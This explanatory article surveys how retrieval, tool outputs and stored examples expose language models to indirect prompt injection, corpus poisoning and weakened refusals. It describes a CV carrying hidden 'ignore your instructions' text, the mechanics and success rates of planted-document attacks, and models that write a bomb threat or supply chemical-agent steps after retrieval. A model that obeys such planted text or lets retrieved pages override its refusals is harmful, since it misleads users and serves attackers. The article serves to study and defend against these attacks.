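# Safety screening of retrieved documents, tool outputs and stored examples for language models

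## What does a model read at run time that its training filters never saw?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly computing which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next and adding one. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, and may first remove unwanted documents with a training-time filter. Once deployed, the model also processes material that reaches it only when somebody uses it, such as pages from a search index, an email, a database record, or a few worked examples that the software copies into the prompt. No training-time filter has checked this material. Safety screening attempts to check it at run time, before the model relies on it.

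### One request, three systems

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop, "My kettle arrived broken. Can I have my money back?" The shop could build its assistant in several ways, and outside text would enter by a different route in each.

With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the assistant answers from documents that the software fetches for each question. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* sets out the usual steps. Before any customer writes, the software splits the shop's documents into passages of at most a few hundred tokens. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another, and a database stores the vectors. When the question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too and passes the model the k passages that lie closest. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*,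 write this top-k retrieval as

$$R(q,\mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q),E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

where $q$ is the question, $\mathcal{D}$ the retrieval corpus of $N$ documents, $E$ the embedding model and $\sigma$ a similarity score such as the dot product. Take vectors of only two numbers. If the question sits at (0.6, 0.8), the refund policy at (0.8, 0.6), the kettle manual at (0, 1) and the careers page at (1, 0), the scores are 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60. With k = 2, the policy and the manual go into the prompt. Nothing in the calculation depends on who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

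Real systems add steps to improve retrieval. In its own tests, Anthropic combined vectors with keyword search, added a line of context to each passage, fetched 150 candidates and used a second model to pick the best 20. The share of relevant passages missing from the final 20 fell from 5.7% to 1.9%. These steps select for relevance, so they can still return a planted passage about refunds when a user asks about refunds.

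An agent can also call tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only requests a tool call and does not run it. The model might emit a structured request to look up order 4417, for example; the shop's code then runs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and may then request something else, such as a refund or a visit to the courier's tracking page. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes the full loop in eight stages, from perceiving the task to reflecting on the output. An agent may choose an action, execute it and observe the result many times in one job, and each pass can bring in new outside text. Even the shop's own order record may contain a delivery note that a stranger typed.

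The last design, a prompt builder, gives the model examples to imitate. The shop keeps an example store of past tickets with the replies its staff gave. For the kettle question, the software finds the most similar tickets, much as a RAG system finds passages, and copies them into the prompt before the new message. Software often formats such examples as earlier turns of the same conversation. *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for the model-testing program lm-evaluation-harness, shows example questions formatted as user messages and their answers as assistant replies. A stored reply then appears in the prompt as one of the model's own earlier replies.

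### One stream of tokens

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, describes how the software turns a chat's separate messages into a single token sequence, often with special marker tokens that show where each speaker begins. Whichever route they came by, the shop's standing instructions, the customer's question, the refund policy, the order record and the old tickets all become one stretch of text for the model to continue.

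The markers help, but they enforce nothing. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that tells a model to score a CV against the job requirements and pastes the CV in below. The candidate has added hidden text asking the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. The software treats the CV as data, but the model processes it as more text, so the hidden request may influence its output. This attack is called an indirect prompt injection when a third party plants the instruction in content that a model reads while working for someone else.

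The security company Preamble reported prompt injection privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Riley Goodside published examples that September. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data.

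The analogy does not extend to the remedy. Databases accept commands and data through separate channels, so nothing in the data can run as a command. Willison wanted the same separation in language models, but in April 2023 he added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture. David C similarly argues that developers may never fully fix the vulnerability, because the model only ever predicts the next token.

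Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, cite an earlier study in which none of the models tested reliably kept instructions and data apart. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical web text wrapped in different speaker markers, so that the probes could learn only how the markers affected the activations. Then they took 200 real conversations and placed the users' messages inside markers meant for tool output. In four models the probes still gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88%, and "tool" never more than 20%, which suggests that the markers did not determine how the models represented the text internally.

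Attacks also succeeded more often when this confusion was stronger. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate was 2% when the planted command registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most. The four models probed had only 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

### Why safeguards from training come too early

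Developers rely on two main safeguards applied during training. A filter keeps material such as detailed weapons chemistry out of the training documents so that the model never learns it. Refusal training then teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

A training filter runs once, so it does not screen pages written later. It also cannot stop the model from reading text in its prompt that developers removed from its training data, a gap that experiments on filtered training data have since examined. Refusal training does carry over to run time, because it changes how the model behaves. But it mostly concerns what users ask for, and the customer with the broken kettle has asked for nothing harmful. Shahriar and colleagues conclude from the studies they survey that safety training does not reliably transfer once developers give a model tools, memory and autonomy.

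### Four kinds of bad content

"Bad content" covers at least four different things, and a check for one can be blind to the others.

The hidden request in the CV is a planted instruction. A detector for such instructions looks for text meant to direct the model, such as commands, appeals to ignore earlier orders, and text made to look like a message from the user. A fact-checker would be little use, since a command is neither true nor false.

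Suppose somebody slips a page into the shop's document collection stating that customers must report breakages within 24 hours, when the real limit is 30 days. The page contains a false claim but no command, and it reads like every other policy page, so an instruction detector has nothing to flag. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that detecting prompt injection does not by itself prevent corpus poisoning, the planting of documents so that a system fetches them and changes its answer. They add that fluent passages which fit the collection also get past screens that look for unusual text.

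Dangerous information can be accurate and come from an honest author. A research assistant that searches scientific papers might fetch one with a working method for making a pathogen spread more easily. An instruction detector would not flag the paper, because it doesn't try to steer the model, and a fact-checker would not flag it, because it contains no errors. Only a check on subject matter would stop it, and that check would let through a false refund deadline for a kettle, because the subject is not dangerous.

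Examples of bad conduct that a model might imitate are harder to detect. Suppose an old ticket shows a clerk refunding a customer without checking the order number. The ticket is accurate, its subject is harmless, and it contains no commands to the model, but the model may copy the clerk and skip the check. To catch this, a screen would have to test whether the conduct in the example is worth repeating, which is different from any of the tests above.

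The categories describe what a text does to the model, so one text can belong to several. Tran and colleagues note that an injected document may serve as misleading evidence, take effect only when a trigger appears, or carry instructions. Any of the four kinds can also arrive by any of the three routes. For example, a false claim can appear in a tool output as well as in a retrieved policy page.

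### Where a screen can sit

The earliest point for screening is storage. When the shop adds a document to its collection, or a ticket to its example store, the software can inspect it once, without time pressure, and record its provenance, meaning where it came from and who could have changed it. But nobody yet knows which questions the document will be used to answer, and screening at storage misses web pages that an agent opens live.

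Researchers have neglected defences that protect stored content. Xu and colleagues sorted 135 studies of RAG security by the stage at which the main attack or defence acts. Of the 64 attack papers, 42 study attacks that begin by poisoning content before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers focus mainly on that stage. Each paper is counted only under its main stage, so the count misses defences that protect storage as a secondary measure, but that can't easily explain such a large imbalance.

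A screen that runs at retrieval can use the question and compare the candidate passages with one another. If five passages give an answer of 30 days and one gives 24 hours, the screen can rank the outlier lower. This works as long as planted passages are a minority of those retrieved.

Just before the model reads a prompt, the software has the exact text that will enter it, including any tool outputs, and can block that text, clean it or mark it as untrusted. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, requires the programs that offer tools to sanitize their outputs and recommends that the receiving application validate results before passing them to the model. Microsoft marks outside text and runs a classifier over it. The company calls such measures probabilistic, meaning they make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out.

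The last point for screening comes after the model has read everything, when an agent is about to act. A screen here checks the proposed action and need not examine the text. If the agent tries to send the kettle refund to a card that isn't on the order, a rule in ordinary code can block it, however persuasive the text that led to the attempt. The software can also ask a person, as in Microsoft's Outlook, where Copilot drafts an email but the user has to approve and send it. Checking actions doesn't protect against the false deadline, though, because the customer reads a wrong answer and gives up.

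*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls for defences at retrieval, prompt assembly and generation, because each stage can miss different threats. According to the paper, measures in the prompt alone are not enough for systems that keep taking in new outside material.

### How to measure a screen

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets the intended result. Suppose testers attack 20 tasks ten times each, and 30 of the 200 attempts succeed, spread across 12 tasks. The rate is 15% per attempt and 60% per task. The per-task rate matters more to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

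The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector wrongly flags. If a detector with a 1% false positive rate screens 10,000 harmless documents and 10 planted ones, and catches 9 of the planted ones, it raises about 109 alarms, of which about 100 are false. At the same rate, a detector that screens 20 harmless passages per question wrongly flags at least one passage for about 18% of questions ($1 - 0.99^{20}$), assuming errors are independent.

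Task utility measures how well the system does its ordinary job, for instance the share of customer questions it answers correctly. If the shop's assistant answers 82 of 100 questions correctly without a screen and 76 with one, the screen lowers utility by six percentage points. A screen that blocked every document would reduce the attack success rate of planted documents to zero, but it would also leave the assistant with no documents to answer from. A buyer can therefore learn little from an attack success rate without a utility figure.

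Zverev and colleagues report both attack success and utility for ASIDE, a change to the model itself that gives each token a different starting internal representation in data than in an instruction. Averaged over the models they trained, the attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one standard set of injections into text and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Utility barely changed for most models, but Mistral 7B scored lower on carrying out instructions and slightly higher on a second test, in which another language model judged the quality of the answers.

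## Does retrieval weaken a model's safety even when nobody is attacking?

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection a training-data filter gives once the removed material reappears in the prompt. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed documents about dual-use biology (research that could serve both medicine and weapons) from the training data of some. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training collection.

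The filter did limit what the models knew. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that stand in for dangerous biology when the tests hid the rival answers, so that a model couldn't guess by comparing them. Their general abilities didn't suffer. They also resisted fine-tuning (further training) through 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

### Filtered models with the source text in the prompt

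O'Brien and colleagues then built a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. Models received only the question in the closed-book version, and the abstract as well in the open-book version. The filtered models did well on the open-book version because they could still find answers in a passage, even though they lacked the facts themselves.

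A second safeguard, circuit breaking, did resist. It adds small trainable components to a finished model, here at six of its layers. Training aims to keep the model's activations (the internal numbers that represent the text) unchanged on ordinary text, but to turn the activations at right angles to their original direction on text about the forbidden subject. In a two-number example, an activation of (1, 0) might become (0, 1). The later layers then no longer receive the pattern they normally work from. The abstract triggers this change, so the model answers badly even when the answer is in its prompt.

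No defence in the study survived fine-tuning combined with open-book access. The attacker must be able to fine-tune the model, so this attack mainly threatens open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking in closed-book tests. An operator who fine-tunes a model protected by circuit breaking on its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident.

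O'Brien and colleagues add two qualifications. First, the model probably adds little, because someone with a search tool could read the paper without it. Their own test fits this point, since a non-expert with the abstract should find the questions easy, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that require combining many papers. Second, a company hosting its own model could use the gap by opening a database of dual-use material to trusted users only. This would work with filtering alone, but circuit breaking would presumably disrupt the model's use of the material for trusted users as well.

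### Harmless documents and harmful questions

In models that did learn about dangerous subjects, retrieval appears to weaken refusal training, even when the documents are harmless.

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieval. A keyword search fetched five paragraphs of English Wikipedia for each question, and a safety classifier judged the answers. Llama-3-8B answered 0.3% of the questions unsafely without retrieval and 9.2% with it.

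Harmful paragraphs explain only a little of this. Two models checked the retrieved documents, and 94.7% of the sets of five contained nothing that both judged unsafe. Given a safe set, Llama-3-8B still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time, compared with 31.5% for an unsafe set. Because safe sets were so common, they preceded most of the unsafe answers:

$$\frac{0.947 \times 0.079}{0.947 \times 0.079 + 0.053 \times 0.315} \approx 0.82$$

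An and colleagues report 81.8%. A perfect screen that replaced every unsafe document set with a safe one would have lowered the model's overall rate only from 9.2% to about 7.9%.

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. At other times it added dangerous material from its own training, despite an instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that refusal training, which mostly involves questions without documents, doesn't carry over well to summarising sources, and that once the model has begun to answer, it draws on whatever it knows.

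One model, Gemma-7B, seemed as safe with retrieval as without it, partly because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents.

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in agents that could decide for themselves whether to search. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia search and 55% with one of the web-search agents. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell less, from 96% to 85% with Wikipedia and 89% with the web. Yu and colleagues then told the agents to consider ethics before searching and to check their answers afterwards. With these instructions, Qwen's refusal rate rose to 84% with Wikipedia and 77% with the web, but GPT-4o-mini's rate with Wikipedia fell further, to 76%.

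In tests by Yu and colleagues, a single retrieved document caused most of the decline in safety, and retrieving many more added little. More accurate search didn't restore safety either. They concluded from this that the decline is largely independent of what the agent retrieves. But they had changed the amount of material and the accuracy of the search, and hadn't replaced relevant pages with irrelevant ones. Two benchmarks published in 2026 made that replacement.

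### Relevance, coupling and stance

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) designed AgentREVEAL, a test framework that separates the effect of a page from the effect of how it reaches the model. They started with 320 harmful requests from an existing benchmark and looked for real, untampered web pages on each topic. They rated each page's stance from 1 (opposes or warns against the requested behaviour) to 5 (supplies what the request asks for). They collected 1,405 pages, with at most one per request at each level, and released them to vetted researchers as HarmURLBench.

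Eight open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then received the requests under four conditions. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and its scores agreed well with human raters' scores.

| Condition | What the model receives | Mean harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The harmful request alone | 1.80 |
| Inline | The page's text pasted into the prompt, with the request | 2.47 |
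| Agent | One message that tells the model to fetch the page and then carry out the request | 2.66 |
| DEFER | A first message that only asks for the page, then a second with the request | 2.44 |

The share of replies scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% in the Control condition to 47.1% in the Agent condition. Nawal and colleagues describe the rise in score for on-topic pages as a sum of three effects:

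$$\Delta H = \alpha + \beta B + \gamma \tilde{s}$$

Here $\Delta H$ is the rise above Control, and $\alpha$ is the part of that rise that comes from having any relevant page, even a cautionary one. $B$ is 1 when the fetch and the harmful request are in the same message and 0 otherwise. The stance rating $s$ is rescaled to $\tilde{s} = (s-1)/4$, which runs from 0 for the most cautionary pages to 1 for the most enabling.

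On average, coupling adds roughly 0.22 (2.66 − 2.44). In the Agent condition, moving from the most cautionary to the most enabling pages adds about 0.66. The most cautionary pages there score 0.45 above Control, and subtracting coupling's 0.22 leaves about 0.23 for relevance if the effects are additive. The equation is only a summary, because the score does not rise evenly with stance. The means at the five stance levels are 2.25, 2.73, 2.71, 2.71 and 2.91, so most of the increase comes between the first two.

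Nawal and colleagues call the coupling effect a commitment bias, meaning that the model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has acted on the request by fetching a page. DEFER separates the fetch from the request but also gives the model an extra turn, which could have explained the improvement. Adding a harmless turn without the separation produced only about a third of DEFER's improvement.

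Even pages that warn against the behaviour raised the mean score from 1.80 to 2.25, or 25%. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat when asked directly, but wrote a detailed one after fetching a fire warden's page about evacuation and incident reporting. The page contained no threat to copy. Nawal and colleagues think such pages activate related knowledge that the model already has. In support, they found that the harmful details in the answers were often absent from the page, and that masking the page's subject-specific keywords restored refusals.

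The test with irrelevant pages supports the same conclusion. When the researchers paired the requests with pages about unrelated subjects, the mean score in the Agent condition fell to 1.72, slightly below Control. These pages covered dangerous subjects, including cash-machine malware, drug synthesis and a software exploit, but they had little effect when they didn't match the request.

The 25% figure depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. Four of the eight belong to the Qwen family, and cautionary pages raised their scores by an average of 0.70, compared with 0.20 for the other four. The rise was statistically reliable in five of the eight models. Pages at different stance levels also differ in length, source and wording, so stance may not explain the whole gradient.

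### When the documents lack the answer

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested whether a retrieved document has to contain the harmful answer to make a model less safe. They asked five open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Each question came with no documents, a set that included the answer, a set on the same topic without the answer, or random harmless articles. Choosing the documents in advance meant that a model couldn't look safe just because a poor search engine had missed the page with the answer.

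All five models produced the most harmful replies when the documents contained the answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, answered 6.4% of the questions correctly without documents and 41.3% when the documents contained the answer. Qwen-2.5-7B went from 15.9% to 82.9%. The judges didn't count every correct reply as harmful, but these scores show how often the models would pass on an answer from the documents.

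Documents that were on topic but didn't contain the answer had mixed effects. The rate of harmful replies returned to roughly its original level or lower for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, rose slightly for Phi-4, and rose clearly for Qwen. When asked how to disperse a chemical agent, Qwen said that the documents lacked the information and then supplied its own steps.

Despite the apparent conflict with AgentREVEAL, the two studies mostly agree on the three models they share. With AgentREVEAL's most cautionary pages, Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score rose from 1.97 to 2.90, while Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B showed no reliable change. The agreement isn't complete, because Gemma became more harmful with pages that discussed the topic without supplying the answer. It is still fair to say that an on-topic page without the answer weakens safety much more in some models than in others.

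Both results also make the earlier finding about Llama-3-8B and safe documents harder to interpret. An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only if two models agreed, so some Wikipedia passages that answer a harmful question may have passed as safe. If so, part of the 7.9% came from answers in the documents. However, An and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that the labelling worked well.

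Models were safest when given random documents, but sometimes only because the documents were irrelevant to the question. Without documents, Phi-4 refused a question about a method for causing fatal car accidents on the grounds that the subject was harmful. With gardening articles, its reply was only that the documents didn't cover the subject. A test that counts both replies as refusals may overstate the model's safety, since the model might answer if the search found a relevant page.

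### Why checking documents one at a time is not enough

The fire warden's page is useful to almost everyone who reads it, and a screen that judges it alone should let it through. The harm arose only when the system retrieved the page for a request to write a bomb threat. A stricter document screen can't solve this, because blocking the page for that user would also block its evacuation advice for everyone else. Screening at storage has the same problem, because no request exists yet.

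Nawal and colleagues tested several checks at different points, most of them built on Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier. Given only the page, Llama Guard 3 flagged 18.8% of the most cautionary pages and 39.4% of the most enabling ones. It let through three quarters of the pages overall.

Replacing full pages with summaries or short passages helped little. With summaries, the mean score was still 0.58 above Control. With passages selected for their similarity to the request, which kept the relevant text, it was 0.88 above Control, about the same as the 0.86 for full pages in the main experiment.

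A classifier that read the request and page together did much better, catching 86.1% of the harmful pairs and flagging none of 488 harmless ones. When the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same page, it caught only 35.0%. Some of those summaries may deserve to pass, but the drop suggests that the classifier had mostly detected the intent in the request. It would then be less useful against a user who split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps.

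The remaining check evaluated the finished reply alongside the request. It cut the share of harmful replies to 5.1% with retrieval and 3.6% without, but its false positive rate was 21 to 25%. Combining it with DEFER narrowed the gap between retrieval and no retrieval from 1.5 to 0.7 percentage points. DEFER suits a system where the user supplies a link or attachment, but an agent that must choose its own search terms usually needs to know the request before it can fetch anything.

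A document screen is still worth having. Documents that contained the answer did the most damage in RAG-Safety-Bench, and a subject-matter check could remove some of them, as well as documents that an attacker has planted. But developers also need a second check on the request, the reply or both, and they need to test the model with retrieval on. An and colleagues found that attack prompts tuned against a model without retrieval mostly failed once retrieval was on, so testing the model alone can make the full system look safer or less safe than it is.

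### How far the results reach

Most of this evidence comes from small open-weight models. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no instruction training and were weaker than other models of their size. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. None of the studies tested leading developers' flagship models as of late 2026.

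The stronger commercial models in these studies usually showed smaller effects. In the tests by An and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% without retrieval to 0.7% with safe documents, though GPT-4o's rose from 3.6% to 11.4%. When Nawal and colleagues tested six commercial models with cautionary pages, the mean score rose by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini Flash models. The coupling effect was positive in five of the six but reversed in DeepSeek-V3, which did worse with DEFER. A model that already refuses firmly seems to keep most of its safety, but each model needs to be tested to confirm this.

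Making a model larger doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the problem. Yu and colleagues tested Gemma models from 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were generally safer, but all became less safe when used as agents. The problem can also occur when the user doesn't supply a link. Nawal and colleagues gave eleven models a search tool and harmful requests without links. Ten used the tool for at least 5% of the requests, and six of those used it for more than a quarter.

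Retrieval could weaken training-time filters as models become more capable. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering became more effective as the models grew. They warn that this may not last, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a missing skill from a few examples that a search tool brings into its prompt. The model would probably have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject first, giving a classifier that monitors its reasoning more text in which to detect the problem.

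## How does a planted document get retrieved and change the answer?

Anyone who can add a page to the shop's collection can plant the false 24-hour deadline, without changing the model or the shop's software.

Attackers can plant documents in many collections. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and anyone can publish a web page for a search engine to index. Private collections also contain text written by outsiders. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) points to company wikis, shared documentation and material imported from third parties. Customers write much of the text in a ticket system, and a security team's library of threat reports may quote attackers' messages.

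### The two conditions

Zou and colleagues showed that a planted text has to meet two conditions. Under the retrieval condition, it must rank among the k passages that score closest to the target question, or the model never sees it. Under the generation condition, it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. Both appear in the quantity that the attacker tries to maximise:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{LLM}\big(q_i,\;R(q_i,\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\big)=a_i\right]$$

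$q_1,\dots,q_M$ are the target questions, $a_i$ is the false answer chosen for $q_i$, and $\Gamma$ is the set of planted texts. $R$ returns the top k passages from the collection $\mathcal{D}$ plus the planted texts. The bracket equals 1 when the model gives the false answer and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the attack success rate.

A planted text has to be retrieved and then change the answer, and it can fail at either step. When Zou and colleagues planted copies of the question alone, the system always retrieved them, but the attack succeeded only 3% of the time. A false paragraph without the question succeeded only 69% of the time on Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries, because the system often failed to retrieve it. Their own attack, which combined the question with the false paragraph, succeeded 97% of the time.

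That result came from 100 questions, with five planted texts for each, in a collection of 2.7 million passages. The success rates were 99% and 91% on two other question sets, with collections of 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages. The attacker could not read the collection or query the model or the retriever, but knew the exact questions in advance.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a customer asks how long she has to report a broken kettle, and the software fetches five passages (k = 5). The five best legitimate passages score 0.84, 0.81, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.70. The attacker's texts resemble the question more closely and score 0.92, 0.90, 0.89, 0.87 and 0.86.

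The last column shows how often the attack succeeded in Zou and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions when that many of the five passages were planted.

| Texts planted | Scores of the five passages fetched (planted in bold) | Planted share | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.92**, 0.84, 0.81, 0.78, 0.74 | 20% | 48% |
| 3 | **0.92**, **0.90**, **0.89**, 0.84, 0.81 | 60% | 84% |
| 5 | **0.92**, **0.90**, **0.89**, **0.87**, **0.86** | 100% | 100% |

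A planted text only needs to score above the cut-off for retrieval, so one at 0.72 would still push out the passage at 0.70. A large collection therefore offers little protection, because a million more pages about toasters would all score below 0.70 and leave the cut-off unchanged. Zou and colleagues still reached 94 to 100% in a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

One planted text can change the answer almost half the time even when it is retrieved with four clean ones, perhaps because clean passages don't always contain the answer. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found that most Natural Questions queries retrieved only one passage with the correct answer, so there may often be only one correct passage against the planted one.

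Retrieving more passages dilutes the planted ones. If an attacker plants five texts and the system retrieves ten passages (k = 10), at most half of those passages can be planted. Zou and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often once k exceeded the number of planted texts. Extra passages help most when they contain the right answer.

### What if the attacker doesn't know the question?

In *POISONCRAFT*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) call it highly unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the user's question. They adapted the PoisonedRAG method to work from sample questions and tried to make the assistant recommend a website. On Natural Questions, with k = 5 and GPT-4o-mini, the adapted attack succeeded 0.9% of the time. On HotpotQA, where the questions are more alike, it succeeded 59% of the time.

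Their own attack, POISONCRAFT, tunes each planted text to lie close to many sample questions at once. It also aims to get a link to the attacker's site into an otherwise correct answer. On Natural Questions, using an open retriever called Contriever, it gave these results:

| k | Questions for which the system fetched a planted text | Success, GPT-4o-mini | Success, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
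| 5 | 37.7% | 31.9% | 37.6% |
| 10 | 47.1% | 31.9% | 46.8% |
| 20 | 56.9% | 31.1% | 56.0% |

Retrieving more texts (a larger k) makes a planted text more likely to be retrieved, but also surrounds it with more genuine text. For GPT-4o-mini, the two effects roughly cancelled out. DeepSeek-R1 recommended the link almost every time it received a planted text. On HotpotQA with the Contriever retriever, the attack succeeded 96 to 98% of the time for both models at every k.

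These figures only partly address the objection. The attacker planted 0.5% of the collection, or about 13,400 documents for Natural Questions, compared with five per question in PoisonedRAG. The sample questions came from the same test set as the real ones, and the attacker had full access to the retriever. When Shao and colleagues tested the planted texts on three OpenAI embedding models, the system retrieved any of them for only 3 to 6% of questions, even with k = 50.

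An attacker doesn't need to know a question's exact wording. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each target question after they had planted their texts, and the attack's success rate on the three question sets fell only from 97, 99 and 91% to 87, 93 and 79%. An attacker can guess, for example, that a shop's customers will ask about refund deadlines. A few texts aimed at one predictable question therefore look like a more realistic threat than thousands aimed at every question.

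### Other attacks and other designs

Zhang and colleagues built RAG Security Bench to compare 13 attacks and seven defences under the same conditions. The default setup used GPT-4o-mini and k = 5. Seven attacks try to make the assistant give a particular wrong answer, and on Natural Questions they succeeded 51 to 97% of the time. Three others try to make it refuse to answer chosen questions, for example by saying that it doesn't know, and succeeded 59 to 87% of the time. The last three try to make it refuse whenever a trigger word appears, and succeeded 99%, 35% and 0% of the time.

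PoisonedRAG itself reached 62%, compared with 97% in the original tests. Google had since withdrawn PaLM 2, the main model in those tests, and Zhang and colleagues think the change of model explains the drop.

For the same benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also added passages containing the correct answers to each collection, in a medium and a large version. PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11% in the medium version and 3% in the large one. The attack that stayed most effective presents its false answer as an update to older records, and its success rate fell from 88% to 50% and 20%. A shop could get some of this protection by stating its refund deadline on many pages, though few organisations document every fact so thoroughly.

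Two of the seven defences, both detectors that look for unusual text, made almost no difference. The best defence, TrustRAG, filters the passages and changes how the model uses them. On Natural Questions it cut the success rates of the seven wrong-answer attacks to between 3 and 6%, but Zhang and colleagues judged its protection across the benchmark only partial.

More elaborate RAG designs usually remained vulnerable because they still answer from what they fetch. One exception, FLARE, skips retrieval when the model doesn't need it. Attacks were also less effective in long conversations, where the software rewrites the latest question using the earlier ones and therefore fetches different passages. All ten language models tested were vulnerable, but Claude was much more resistant than the rest.

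The benchmark's default system lacks two steps that are common in commercial products. One is splitting documents into passages, which can break up a planted document, as Nie, Li and colleagues found in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026). With the smallest passages they tried, the best surviving piece of a PoisonedRAG document typically kept about a third of the full document's similarity to the question. But the original PoisonedRAG attack used false paragraphs of only about 30 words, which would often fit whole into one passage.

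The other is a reranker, a second model that picks the best candidates after the first search. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes rerankers trained only on honest documents, with the user's question added to every candidate so that planted copies of it gave no advantage. These rerankers cut PoisonedRAG's success rate against Llama3-8B from 72.6% to between 32 and 35%. Both research groups then wrote planted texts that get through these steps much more often, so the steps protect less against an attacker who expects them.

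### False claims and planted instructions

*PoisonedRAG* plants false claims, while the POISONCRAFT texts include an instruction to recommend the link. *RAGuard* (2026) describes a defence against false facts in a collection and explicitly excludes planted instructions.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, one reranker cut the success of planted instructions from 67.2% to 2.4%, but the success of plain false paragraphs, with no copied question to help them rank, fell only from 37.0% to 27.6%. A model that judges relevance may rank an instruction low because it is a poor answer to a customer's question, while a well-written lie about the deadline appears to answer it.

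Language models also differ in which kind misleads them. Zhurekbay and colleagues planted a single text of at most 100 words for each question, using questions that the system answered correctly when nobody attacked it. These are the ranges of success rates across three question sets, with no defence in place:

| Model | Plain false claim | False claim presented as an update | Instruction-style text |
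|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25–44% | 36–57% | 36–59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40–66% | 80–91% | 91–99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30–46% | 69–91% | 53–57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 35–49% | 46–60% | 34–43% |

GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o on all three. GPT-5.5 resisted instructions much better than GPT-5.2 but was nearly as easy to mislead with a supposed update, so a model can evidently get better at ignoring planted commands without becoming sceptical of planted facts.

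These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the test counted any reply that mentioned the false answer, even to reject it. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) counted replies that mentioned an answer separately from those that endorsed it, and found that the choice of criterion can change which defence looks best.

The quality of the fabricated evidence also matters. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested how well GPT-5 recognises false claims when fabricated evidence accompanies them. In the hardest group, GPT-5 recognised 95% of the claims with no evidence attached and 99% with evidence from a baseline method. It recognised 39% after one round of refining the evidence and 25% after five rounds.

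### Planted pages on the live web

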